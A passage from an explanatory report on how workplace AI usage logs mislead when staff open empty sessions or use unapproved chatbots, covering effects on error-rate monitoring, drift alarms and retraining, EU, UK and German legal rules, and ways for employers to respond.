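Dishonest answers are a bigger problem because a larger sample doesn't correct them. If handlers said they had done 20 of the 50 outside-tool claims by hand, the estimate of outside use would fall from 25% to 15%. Handlers therefore need to be able to answer without penalty. The insurer could keep the answers out of performance reviews and have someone other than the handler's manager ask the questions. It should also decide beforehand what to do if a handler reveals that customer data went to a public chatbot, since it may have legal duties that it can't promise to ignore.

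If the claim is recent and the file is open, a handler can point to the photograph that the approved tool couldn't read, or show which paragraph came from a chatbot. The interviewer can compare the handler's account with the recorded times and ask about any difference. The account is still self-reported, and no study described here has tested such an audit on workplace AI, so the insurer shouldn't assume that its promise of no penalty has made everyone honest.

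### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Main errors | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Low, once sessions carry claim numbers | Misses empty sessions that look normal, and can't identify outside tools | Links every handler's AI use to their claims |
| Process mining | High, because analysts must prepare the data and experts must review the alarms | Raises false alarms and misses workarounds that have become common | Examines the order and timing of everyone's work |
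| Estimate from documents | Moderate, with new reference texts whenever AI models change | Mistakes some writing styles for AI, and can't identify the tool | Low for staff if the insurer removes their names |
| Random audit | About 50 hours of handlers' time at 15 minutes a claim, plus the interviewers' time | Has a sampling margin and depends on honest answers | High for the claims it picks, none for the rest |

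For most deployers, reconciliation and a random audit seem to be the best combination. Reconciliation covers every claim with little effort, and the audit can show what the mismatches mean. Process mining is harder to justify unless the deployer also wants to improve the process. The document estimate is most useful for claims without a session.

A single audit will eventually go out of date. Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues followed ten healthcare workarounds over time and found that some stayed stable while others changed suddenly (*The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, 2024). The insurer could reconcile its records every month and repeat the audit when the share of claims without a session changes sharply. But that share wouldn't change if handlers kept opening sessions while doing more of the work elsewhere, so the insurer would also need to audit at regular intervals.

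## What happens to safety monitoring when the usage data mislead?

To report on an AI tool's safety, a deployer may divide the number of mistakes by the number of logged uses. Empty sessions make the number of uses too large, and mistakes made with other tools are not counted.

Suppose the insurer counts an error whenever an AI draft leads to a wrong decision on a claim, such as refusing one that the policy covers, and that it finds every error the approved tool causes. Real reviewers would miss some, but assuming they don't lets us separate the effects of bad usage data from those of bad reviewing.

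### Dilution

Handlers relied on the approved tool's drafts for 5,000 claims. If 1% of those drafts led to a wrong decision, the tool caused 50 errors. The other 3,000 sessions caused none, because handlers discarded the draft or had never wanted one. The log still counts them as uses, so the insurer divides 50 errors by 8,000 sessions:

- **Logged error rate** = log validity × error rate in real use = 62.5% × 1% = 0.625%

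Sessions that staff open only for show *dilute* the logged error rate, so the more of them there are, the safer the tool appears. Suppose two teams use the tool equally well, with errors in 1% of real sessions and none in sessions opened for show. If half of one team's sessions are real and 90% of the other's are, their logged error rates will be 0.5% and 0.9%. A manager might then send the second team for extra training, when its rate is higher only because it fakes fewer sessions.

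Sessions with no real task also dilute the evidence that staff are checking the tool's work. The insurer's handlers discarded 1,000 drafts, which is 12.5% of all sessions but 16.7% of the 6,000 sessions with a real task. The lower figure understates how often staff reject the tool's drafts.

The insurer can correct this distortion fairly easily. If it knows its log validity, it can divide the logged rate by that figure to recover the 1%. If it records which drafts reached the claim file, it can count only those.

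The correction works only if the insurer traces each error to the right tool. Suppose, as before, that handlers opened a session on 1,000 claims and then used an outside tool to decide them. If that tool was wrong 3% of the time, 30 wrong decisions would be linked to sessions in the approved tool. An investigator who matched errors to sessions by claim number would blame the approved tool for 80 errors instead of 50. The logged rate would then be 80 ÷ 8,000, or 1%, which is correct only by accident. The insurer could spend months searching its own tool for the causes of errors the outside tool made.

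### Selection

The approved tool's error rate, even when correct, covers only part of the insurer's AI use. Let c be log coverage, r_in the error rate of the approved tool in real use and r_out the error rate of the outside tools:

- **True error rate** = c × r_in + (1 − c) × r_out

The log covers two thirds of AI-assisted claims. If the outside tools are wrong on 3% of the other 2,500 claims, they add 75 errors, for a total of 125 in 7,500 AI-assisted claims. The true error rate would then be 1.67%, over two and a half times the 0.625% in the log.

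The outside tools might be better than this, as some staff who choose them believe. If their error rate were 0.5%, the true rate would be 0.83%, which is lower than the approved tool's 1% but still higher than the diluted figure in the log. An outside tool can also do harm that doesn't appear in any error rate, for example if a handler gives it a customer's medical history.

The insurer's log leaves out a third of AI-assisted claims, so it can't support a report to the board that "our staff's use of AI has an error rate of 0.6%". The omission is defensible if the insurer uses the figure only to describe the approved tool, which it could say was all the log was meant to monitor.

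### When the hard claims leave

Selection does the most damage when the unlogged work is riskier than the logged work. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 claims are hard ones, such as disputed fires, and they account for 30 of the approved tool's 50 errors. Handlers notice that the drafts for these claims are poor and start using an outside tool for them, without opening a session in the approved one. The outside tool also gets 3% of the hard claims wrong.

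| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the log | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Claims that relied on the approved tool | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors from the approved tool | 50 | 20 |
| **Logged error rate** | **0.625%** | **0.29%** |
| Claims that relied on outside tools | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Errors from outside tools | 75 | 105 |
| Errors from all AI tools | 125 | 125 |
| **True error rate** | **1.67%** | **1.67%** |

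The logged error rate falls by more than half, but customers receive the same number of wrong decisions as before. Correcting for dilution wouldn't reveal this, because the approved tool's error rate in real use has also fallen, from 1% to 0.5%. If the provider had released an update that month, the update would seem to have greatly reduced errors.

The fall in sessions from 8,000 to 7,000 is a clue, but handlers with a usage target might hide it by opening an empty session on each hard claim before using the outside tool. The log would then still contain 8,000 sessions, and its error rate would be even lower, at 0.25%.

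Something similar could happen with medical scribes. If the Vanderbilt clinicians who doubted the scribe on complicated patients write those notes themselves, the scribe will handle mostly simpler visits, and its error rate will be a poor guide to what would happen if the hospital made everyone use it.

Selective use can also make a tool look worse than it is. If handlers used chatbots for routine letters and saved the approved tool for disputed fire claims, the tool's logged error rate would rise even though the tool hadn't changed. The insurer has to know which claims are being handled outside the tool before it can tell whether the logged error rate is too high or too low.

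The distortion can spread to the tests that deployers run before launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, cites advice to compare those tests with results from real use so that each can improve the other. If the insurer had tested the tool on a representative set of claims and found an error rate of 1%, it might conclude from the log's 0.29% that the test was too harsh. Making the test easier would be a mistake, because the log no longer includes the hard claims that were in the test.

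### Why the insurer can't just fill in the gaps

The harm from missing data depends on why they are missing. If the tool broke down on a few random afternoons, the remaining claims would still be typical, and the error rate calculated from them would be about right. If handlers skipped the tool on one recorded type of claim more than on others, the insurer could give the remaining claims of that type more weight when calculating the error rate.

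Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a case is missing depends on what the analyst wants to measure, even after allowing for everything on record. For example, a handler reads a file, suspects that the tool will get it wrong and uses a chatbot instead. The claims system doesn't record that suspicion, so two claims with identical records can have different chances of appearing in the log.

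Suppose the insurer can identify the hard claims, and 100 of the 1,000 stay in the approved tool. It could count each of these ten times to stand in for the missing 900. If 3 of the 100 had errors, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which is very imprecise. The estimate would also be biased if handlers had kept the claims that looked easiest in the approved tool. Even a perfect correction would only show how the approved tool would have done on the missing claims, not how the outside tool actually did.

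### Bounds on the true error rate

When the insurer knows nothing about the outside tools, it can still work out the lowest and highest possible error rates by assuming that those tools are always right or always wrong:

- **Lowest possible rate** = c × r_in = 0.67 × 1% ≈ 0.67%
- **Highest possible rate** = c × r_in + (1 − c) ≈ 0.67% + 33.3% = 34%

The range is always as wide as the share of AI-assisted work missing from the log. A range of 0.67% to 34% does not help the insurer decide whether AI is safe to use on claims. It is still a useful starting point, because narrowing it requires an assumption or new evidence, which the insurer can then evaluate.

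If the insurer assumes that outside tools get no more than one claim in ten wrong, the upper bound falls to 4%. Checking some of the missing work is better than assuming. For example, if a random audit identified 50 claims that handlers did with outside tools, and reviewers rechecked them all and found no errors, the insurer could be fairly confident that the outside error rate was below about 6% (explained below). The true overall rate could then be at most about 2.7%.

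When the hard claims left the logs, log coverage fell from 67% to 53%, so the possible range widened to between 0.27% and 47%. The insurer's dashboard would show its best safety result in the month when the insurer knew least about its AI use.

### What a month without incidents can prove

Deployers may be even more reassured by a log with no incidents at all. Suppose the insurer looks for something rarer than a wrong decision, such as a payment to the wrong person, and finds none. The probability of this depends on the chance p that a single use causes an incident and the number of uses n:

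- **Chance of no incidents** = (1 − p)^n

A common convention is to reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a simple approximation, known as the *rule of three*:

- **Upper limit on the incident rate** ≈ 3 ÷ n

Nobody relied on the output of 3,000 of the 8,000 sessions, so those sessions couldn't have caused a wrong payment. The correct n is therefore 5,000, which gives a limit of 0.06%, or about one incident in 1,700 uses. Using all 8,000 sessions would understate the limit at 0.0375%, or about one in 2,700.

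A limit of one in 1,700 means that the evidence can't rule out an incident rate that high. The real rate may be much lower. If it were one in 5,000, the insurer would have a 37% chance of getting through 5,000 uses without an incident.

The rule assumes that the insurer would notice every incident. If it would notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.12%. The rule also assumes that the uses are independent. Suppose the tool always misreads one new type of policy, and no customer with that policy has made a claim yet. Another 5,000 claims under old policies would lower the calculated limit without making the insurer any safer.

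Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of work in the log. It doesn't cover claims that handlers processed with outside tools. If handlers had already moved the hard claims to those tools, the limit also wouldn't show how the approved tool would handle them. A month with no recorded problems on simple claims would therefore not justify an insurer's decision to give the tool disputed fire claims.

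The same arithmetic applies to the Australian infrastructure interviews, in which nobody reported a major incident. Even if the 27 organisations had been a random sample and certain of their records, the upper limit on the share of organisations with a major incident would be about 3 ÷ 27, or one in nine. They are unlikely to be that certain, because of what Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call assurance erosion.

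### False and missed drift alarms

An AI tool can become less accurate after its launch because the conditions it works in change, a problem known as *drift*. The *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the FDA, the American medical regulator, asked how companies monitor AI devices in use and gives examples of such changes, including changes in patients, clinical practice and input data. Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when a tool's inputs or results move too far from their usual pattern. The request notes that users' behaviour can also affect a system's performance.

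When staff change how they use the tool, an alarm can go off even though the tool is working as before. If the insurer dropped its usage target and the 2,000 empty sessions disappeared, the logged error rate would rise by a third from the month before, to 50 ÷ 6,000, or 0.83%. Engineers might then search for a fault in a tool that hadn't changed.

Dilution can also delay an alarm that should go off. Suppose the insurer has decided to investigate if the error rate reaches 1% and applies that threshold to the log. With a log validity of 62.5%, the error rate in real use would have to reach 1.6% before the investigation began.

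Alarms based on inputs have a similar weakness. Suppose a storm doubles the number of disputed claims and handlers take all the extra ones to a chatbot. The mix of claims in the approved tool would stay the same, so its alarm would not go off even though the insurer's work had changed a great deal. Comparing the tool's inputs with the claims system, instead of with last month's log, would reveal the difference. It would also have caught the earlier move of hard claims, which fell from 20% of the claims that relied on the approved tool to none.

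The insurer's alarms don't cover the outside tools. A chatbot's provider could replace the underlying model overnight, and thousands of claims could depend on the new model before anyone at the insurer knew.

Better alarms are hard to build even without these problems. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a change needs action. They also cite research that found that *ground truth*, the correct answers used to check a tool's output, is often late, expensive or unavailable. That makes it tempting to treat whatever staff did with a draft as the correct answer.

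### Retraining on the log

The temptation is greatest when a provider uses the log to improve the tool. A simple approach would be to treat drafts handlers accepted as good examples and drafts they rejected as bad ones. Some providers promise business customers not to train on their data, but a deployer may still use its own log to adjust the tool or choose its test cases.

Each kind of workaround would then corrupt a different part of the training data. Sessions that staff opened only to raise the usage count would add requests nobody needed answered. Drafts that handlers approved without reading would train the tool to repeat its mistakes, since the insurer's 5,000 accepted drafts include 50 that led to wrong decisions. A rejected draft might have been accurate but written in a style the handler disliked.

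Claims that handlers complete without the tool are missing from its training data. Once handlers stopped using it for hard claims, the accepted drafts would contain only 20 mistakes in 4,000, so the training data would look cleaner than before but include no disputed fires. A tool retrained on those drafts might get worse at disputed fires, or at least stop improving. Handlers would then have another reason not to use it for those claims, and the next round of training data would again include none.

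That loop is a prediction from how such training works, and researchers have not measured it among office staff. It would be weaker if the provider had other customers whose staff still used the tool on hard claims. But the loop is plausible enough that a deployer should compare its training examples with its workload before training on the examples. Participants in NIST's workshops also said that the feedback loop between people and AI systems gets too little thought.

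### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many tools for recruitment, education and access to essential services. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not ordinary claims, so the insurer's tool may well fall outside these rules. The rules would probably apply to an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants.

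According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions for use, and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. Financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance meet the general monitoring duty by doing so.

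Providers have a matching duty, called *post-market monitoring*. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources.

Neither article requires anyone to measure log validity or log coverage. A deployer could keep every log for six months and send the provider accurate copies, even though three eighths of the logged uses were not real. When a handler makes a bad decision with an outside chatbot, the approved system has not malfunctioned, so its provider may never hear that staff had stopped trusting it with that kind of work. The chatbot's logs are on another company's servers, outside the deployer's control.

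It is also unclear who would be responsible for the chatbot. An employer that had forbidden it could argue that it wasn't the deployer, because nobody had used the chatbot under its authority. A regulator might reply that the employee was doing the employer's work. Responsibility may depend on how much the employer knew and tolerated.

The European Union postponed most of these duties through amendments adopted in July 2026. The rules on high-risk systems, including Article 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The reason given in the amendments is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as August 2026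 and August 2027.

Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. However, it covers checking whether high-risk systems continue to meet requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template for providers. An earlier version of the Act would have let the Commission impose a template.

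Many existing tools may remain exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2026 recruitment tool for years without any duty under Article 26, provided the tool's design stayed much the same.

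### NIST's workshops and medical regulators

The NIST report is the most direct official treatment of these problems so far. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring, including monitoring whether a system still works as intended and how people interact with it. They suggest that researchers may have neglected how people interact with AI, since it took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers.

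Several of the practitioners' complaints match the distortions described above. Some staff with approved AI tools still use personal accounts for certain questions, and one participant described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where". Participants named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle, along with the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. Relying on usage logs is an example, since the deployer already has them. Participants also thought organisations did too little with the usage data they collected.

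The report collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how common these problems are. It also leaves out how to measure AI adoption and concentrates on monitoring AI systems. That limit is sensible for a report on monitoring, but an organisation that divided the work the same way could miss the selection problem. Its adoption team might know that a third of AI-assisted work happened outside the monitored system, while its safety team published an error rate that excluded that work.

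Medical regulators have moved towards monitoring AI in use because testing before sale isn't enough. *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) summarises trials that the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, ran with AI products. It concluded that real-world performance can be hard to reproduce in controlled settings, and that robust monitoring after sale is therefore critical.

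That conclusion is right, but it makes the quality of usage data more important. A scribe that doctors switch on only for easy consultations could pass both its tests and its monitoring. The FDA's request for comment comes closer to this problem. It asked what data companies rely on (such as health records, device logs and patient reports), how they deal with incomplete data, and how patterns of use affect a device's performance over time. The request, which closed in December 2025, was not guidance and did not propose any rules.

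The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* says that organisations that adopt a medical device, such as hospitals, have a responsibility to help its developer monitor it. For a scribe, useful help would include reporting how many eligible consultations doctors held without using it, which the developer can't get from its own servers.

### What AI companies can learn from their own data

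AI companies have usage data from far more people than any employer does, and some publish studies of it. Anthropic's Clio, for example, analyses large numbers of conversations and reports overall patterns without showing individual conversations. Such studies can show what people commonly ask for, how this changes and what uses nobody planned for. They can also include work that employers have no record of, such as when an insurer's claims handler pastes a claim into a chatbot on a private account.

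But the provider doesn't know the context. It may be able to tell that someone asked about an insurance claim, but not that they worked for this insurer, that the insurer had its own tool, or that they had just opened an empty session in it. Once the handler copies the answer into another program, the provider can't tell whether the answer changed the decision. Claims that handlers settle by hand don't appear in any provider's data.

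This divides the evidence about the insurer's 10,000 claims. The approved tool's provider has 8,000 sessions, of which 3,000 contributed nothing. The outside tools' providers have conversations about 2,500 claims, mixed in with millions of others. Each side would need the other's records to calculate log coverage, and would also need the insurer's records to calculate the share of eligible claims handled with AI.

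Rao and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers as acknowledging that Clio can't definitively determine what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems with different users. Because of the first limit, the plausible questions that employees at the medical-device company asked only to reach 200 could all look like real demand in a published study.

Protecting privacy also reduces detail, a trade-off that the Clio paper describes. A summary of broad patterns could miss a rare but dangerous use. Providers and deployers can't always solve this by combining their records, because activity logs may contain personal data that the law protects, and providers' privacy commitments to business customers may prevent them from sharing it.

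A deployer therefore shouldn't use a provider's study as a check on its own log. If a study found that most conversations about insurance were harmless, that would be weak evidence about how the insurer's handlers deal with disputed fire claims.

### How much complaints and outcomes can help

One answer is that serious mistakes eventually come to light, whichever tool caused them. A customer whose valid insurance claim is refused can complain without knowing about the usage log. Patients return to hospital, auditors find wrong payments and courts overturn decisions. Records of these events start from the result, so neither dilution nor bypass affects them.

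If one in five of the insurer's AI errors leads to a successful complaint, the 125 errors would produce about 25 complaints a month, both before and after the hard claims left the approved tool. Because complaints would hold steady while the logged error rate fell by more than half, the insurer should doubt that its tool had improved. It could learn more by matching complaints to the log. The approved tool caused 50 of the 125 errors before the move and 20 afterwards, so its share of the complaints would fall from about 10 in 25 to 4 in 25.

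That is real protection, and probably the best reason not to judge safety from usage data alone. It is less likely to detect small changes. With an average of 25 complaints a month, the count would usually vary between 15 and 35 by chance. If AI errors rose by a fifth, the expected count would rise to 30, and the insurer could take many months to notice.

Complaints also depend on who is harmed. A customer who receives £2,000 too much is unlikely to object, so overpayments could go on for years. Someone whose private details went to a chatbot may never find out. ABHI, which represents British health technology companies, argues that medical AI software tends to cause harm indirectly, for example by misleading people or encouraging them to trust it too much. It says detecting this harm requires performance monitoring, because regulators can't rely on "smoking gun" events.

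Incident reports also have gaps because someone has to choose to make them. Participants in NIST's workshop said that organisations have little incentive to report AI incidents, and that incident monitoring currently depends heavily on news coverage. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, people may not report a problem if doing so is too much trouble or they don't know they can. The workshop participants also warned that automatic requests for feedback are likely to attract answers only from unhappy users. The insurer can use such answers to find faults, but not to estimate how often they occur.

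A handler who used a forbidden chatbot has a reason not to report its mistakes, because a report would reveal the use. The handler could correct the letter, apologise to the customer and record the problem as a clerical error. The insurer would then have an accurate record of the complaint but the wrong cause, and might respond by retraining staff on spelling and data entry.

Outcome data are better at showing that something is wrong than at showing which tool caused it. Handlers also make errors when they settle claims by hand, and the insurer can't tell from a complaint whether the mistake came from a person, the approved tool or a chatbot. It would have to ask the handler.

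## How can a deployer respond without driving use further out of sight?

Whether the handler answers honestly depends on what they expect the insurer to do with the answer. Monitoring has the same problem, because staff who know their employer is looking for outside AI tools may stop using them or may use them where the employer can't see.

Suppose the insurer announces that it will check its network for chatbots, and the traffic disappears within a month. Handlers had been using outside tools on 2,500 claims. If they now do those claims with the approved tool or by hand, log coverage has risen from 67% to 100%. If they have moved the outside tools to their phones, coverage is still 67%, but the network log looks the same as if they had stopped, so the insurer has lost one of its few ways of detecting this use.

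### When an evaluator can see AI use

The best evidence on how being watched affects AI use comes from a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred pictures each into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After classifying a picture, workers saw the answer of an AI model that was right 85% of the time and could switch to that answer. A personnel specialist would score the workers, and the scores would help decide who got a second job at double the pay.

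For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted job again.

Workers switched their answers on 30.5% of images when switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible. When it was visible, their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but were no more accurate on them and no better at telling good AI advice from bad. The loss in accuracy was about the same as if they had ignored some of the AI's suggestions at random.

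Reassurance didn't help. Half of the workers whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their strong track records, and they used the AI just as little as the other half. Many said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

Their worry was realistic. Almog later paid some of the same workers to score each other, with a bonus that depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of AI use. A worker who wants the most accurate answer should switch whenever they are less confident than the AI. If they expect that penalty, the cut-off falls:

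- **Switch if your own confidence is below** 85% − 36% = 49%

Someone who was 60% sure would then keep their own answer, even though the AI was more likely to be right. The same model predicts that rewarding visible AI use would also reduce accuracy, because workers would give up answers they had good reason to trust. Almog didn't test that prediction, but if it holds, an insurer could make decisions worse by praising handlers for accepting drafts.

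*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a companion experiment, found that people used AI less when others could see them using it, even though no money was at stake. Participants from ethnic minorities cut back more than white participants. The Upwork experiment found no such difference, so it is unclear whether monitoring affects some groups more than others.

These experiments show that making AI use visible can reduce it, but they didn't measure whether people moved to another tool. The Upwork job was short, and a stranger did the scoring. Almog expects larger effects in ordinary jobs, where staff are less sure what their managers value. That is plausible, but the effect could be smaller or reversed in a company that openly encourages AI.

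### Bans and unclear rules

The evidence that restrictions push AI use out of sight is weaker because it comes mainly from what people say about themselves or their staff. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that didn't allow generative AI, and some of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop to protect themselves. One, who sometimes had colleagues reporting to them, had "turned a blind eye" to other people's use.

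These professionals had more to lose from a ban than most staff, because AI helped them keep up with sighted colleagues. Their accounts support the Australian managers' prediction that bans would move AI use to personal devices, but neither study can show how many people would stop using AI altogether under a ban.

Vague rules can encourage concealment too. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of 19 office workers, some hid their AI use from people who might think less of them, and unclear rules made this worse. According to the study, this silence also stops colleagues from learning from each other. At the insurer, a handler who found that a chatbot misread one type of policy would be unlikely to warn anyone.

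### What UK law allows

The law also limits how closely a deployer can watch its staff. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* is guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Consent is rarely a valid basis for monitoring, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Many employers rely instead on their "legitimate interests", which means passing three tests:

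- **Purpose:** the employer has a legitimate reason to monitor.
- **Necessity:** the monitoring is needed for that purpose.
- **Balance:** the workers' interests, rights and freedoms don't override the employer's reason.

An insurer that wants to know how much claims work goes through outside tools has a legitimate purpose. But if a count for each team would be enough, a list of every handler's visits to ChatGPT would probably fail the necessity test. The ICO gives the example of an employer that finds a few remote workers starting late and responds by taking webcam pictures of everyone. Taking the pictures is likely to be unlawful because the employer could have checked login times and asked the workers to explain any differences.

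Another of its examples shows how an incomplete log can be a legal problem as well as a statistical one. An employer judges staff by their time in a case management system, but some staff have adjustments that mean they do certain tasks outside it. The monitoring is unfair unless the employer takes that outside work into account. A blind claims handler who can't use the approved tool with a screen reader could similarly look like a non-user.

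Employers can't freely reuse the data either. The ICO says a company that collects network data to plan office space shouldn't use it to judge performance without a new legal basis and a fresh assessment. The insurer should therefore be careful about using its licence management log to rank handlers. A written ban on chatbots is also a poor justification for monitoring if managers have been quietly tolerating them.

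Employers must assess privacy risks before any high-risk monitoring, such as recording keystrokes or using the results in ways that could cost someone money. They should normally consult staff and must tell them what data they collect, except in rare cases such as suspected crime. Reading prompts needs more justification than counting them, because a prompt might reveal an employee's illness or trade union membership.

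### Works councils in Germany

German employers may have to negotiate with their works council, a body that employees elect to represent them, before collecting any data. The Works Constitution Act (official English translation from juris) gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), the Federal Labour Court has held that a device only has to be suitable for monitoring. An AI tool that logs each employee's use would usually qualify.

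If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns that a council may also ask a court to stop an employer from introducing a tool, or to suspend one that staff already use. Staff questionnaires need the council's approval too, so a German insurer should check with the council before surveying handlers about shadow AI. Negotiations over IT systems typically take months, according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025).

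In 2024, the Hamburg labour court considered an employer that let staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The law firm Littler explains that the works council had no co-determination right over those accounts because the employer couldn't monitor them. HR Policy Global's *Germany* (2024) lists the conditions, which include that the employer doesn't monitor network traffic and has no contract with OpenAI for log data. An employer can therefore avoid negotiating with the works council by choosing an arrangement that leaves it with no usage log.

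These rules may change, because the governing coalition wants to make it easier to introduce AI at work and employers are pressing for reform. But *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that the main employers' and union confederations agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities without settling the role of co-determination.

Negotiation may also make monitoring more accurate. Staff have little reason to believe a manager who promises not to use the log in appraisals, but they may trust a written agreement that their representatives can enforce. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* advises employers to work out what monitoring an AI system makes possible and how much of it they intend to use, which would be useful for a deployer in any country.

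### The case for blocking

Some information shouldn't reach an unapproved tool even once. Canale and Soulis give the example of Samsung, which banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot. It is better to learn about such a leak from an honest employee than not at all, but the code has still left the company.

They also cite IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which one organisation in five suffered a breach due to shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. Those organisations may have had weaker security in general, so the extra cost isn't necessarily due to AI. Even so, an employer that holds medical records can justify keeping them out of public chatbots without a precise estimate.

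Suppose 500 of the insurer's 2,500 claims handled with outside tools include medical records. The insurer blocks chatbots for the handlers of these claims, who stop using them on 400 claims but switch to using them on their phones for the other 100. The insurer can no longer detect those 100 on its network, but it has kept 400 customers' records away from an outside company. If the aim is to protect those records, that benefit justifies the lost visibility. Blocking chatbots for routine letters with no personal details would protect much less, while hiding just as much use from the insurer.

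Blocking can also be less intrusive than monitoring. The ICO describes an employer that blocks personal email and social media sites so that it doesn't have to monitor whether staff use them. But the insurer's handlers would still need a way to do the work. If they were using chatbots because the approved tool can't summarise a medical report, the insurer should fix that before it introduces the block, or at the same time.

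### Matching the response to the cause

| Response | Cause it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or replace the approved tool | Poor drafts or a missing feature | Staff may keep their old habits |
| Lower or drop the usage target | Sessions opened for the count | Staff may think management has lost interest in the tool |
| Keep usage data out of appraisals | Fear of being judged | Staff have to believe the promise |
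| Let staff disclose outside use without penalty | Hidden use of other tools | The employer may have legal duties it can't waive |
| Show a notice instead of blocking | Staff don't know the rules | People may click through without reading |
| Report use by team, without names | Fear of being singled out | Small teams can still identify people |
| Block outside tools | Data too sensitive to leave the company | Remaining use becomes harder to detect |

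Two of these responses have fairly direct evidence. When the medical-device company cut its target from 200 queries to 100, most of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. The private condition in Almog's experiment resembles keeping usage data out of appraisals, because the specialist judged people by their results without seeing how much they had used AI. The case for the other responses rests more on interviews and reasoning.

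Replacing the tool can improve the log even if nobody changes how they work. If the insurer bought a business version of the chatbot its handlers already preferred, and they used it for the same 2,500 claims, that use would start to appear in a log the insurer controlled. The insurer would still need to test the chatbot on claims, because approving it doesn't make its answers more accurate.

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) argues that requiring everyone to disclose AI use would produce formal compliance while concealment continued. The paper analysed 1,250 interviews about AI use at work. Where the interviews touched on how much effort had gone into a piece of work, 82% of people described letting AI obscure it and only 5.5% described trying to avoid that. People were much more careful about whether they could stand behind what they had written. The paper recommends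 deciding which parts of a person's involvement need to be open to inspection, and by whom.

That argument comes from interviews, not a policy test, but the insurer could easily apply it. A box marked "AI used" on every claim would soon mean little if most handlers ticked it automatically. The insurer would learn more about risk by asking who checked the policy terms and which tool had access to the customer's file.

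Asking directly may also work better than waiting for people to volunteer. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 39% said they would disclose AI use only if a client asked, and 7% said they wouldn't disclose it at all. Clients rarely gave them clear written rules. Employees have different incentives, and what people say they would disclose may differ from what they do, but some staff may not have mentioned their AI use only because nobody has asked.

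Reporting by team protects people only if the teams are large enough. If a report shows that four handlers on a team of five used a chatbot, their manager can probably guess who they are. Comparing reports can also expose someone. If the count falls from seven to six in the month when one handler leaves and nothing else changes, that handler was probably a user. The insurer could combine small teams and report quarterly, which would still be enough to estimate log coverage.

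### An order of investigation

Suppose the insurer's dashboard shows AI use on 80% of claims, but claims take as long as they did before the tool and customers complain just as often. The insurer should first consult its staff and write down what it wants to know and who will see the results. It can then start with the data it already has.

The easiest check takes an analyst an afternoon, reading how the provider defines a "use" and then plotting each handler's monthly total. A spike at exactly 80 sessions, the monthly target, would point to the target as a cause. The insurer could test this by dropping the target for a random half of its teams. It should go on to the next check whether or not there is a spike.

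That check involves matching sessions to claims and seeing what happened to each draft. It may take a few days if sessions already have claim numbers.

| What the insurer finds | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sessions are mostly for one type of claim | The tool lacks a feature or does those claims badly | Test the tool on that type |
| Missing sessions are mostly on busy days | The tool takes too long to use, or the team is short of staff | Time the task and review staffing |
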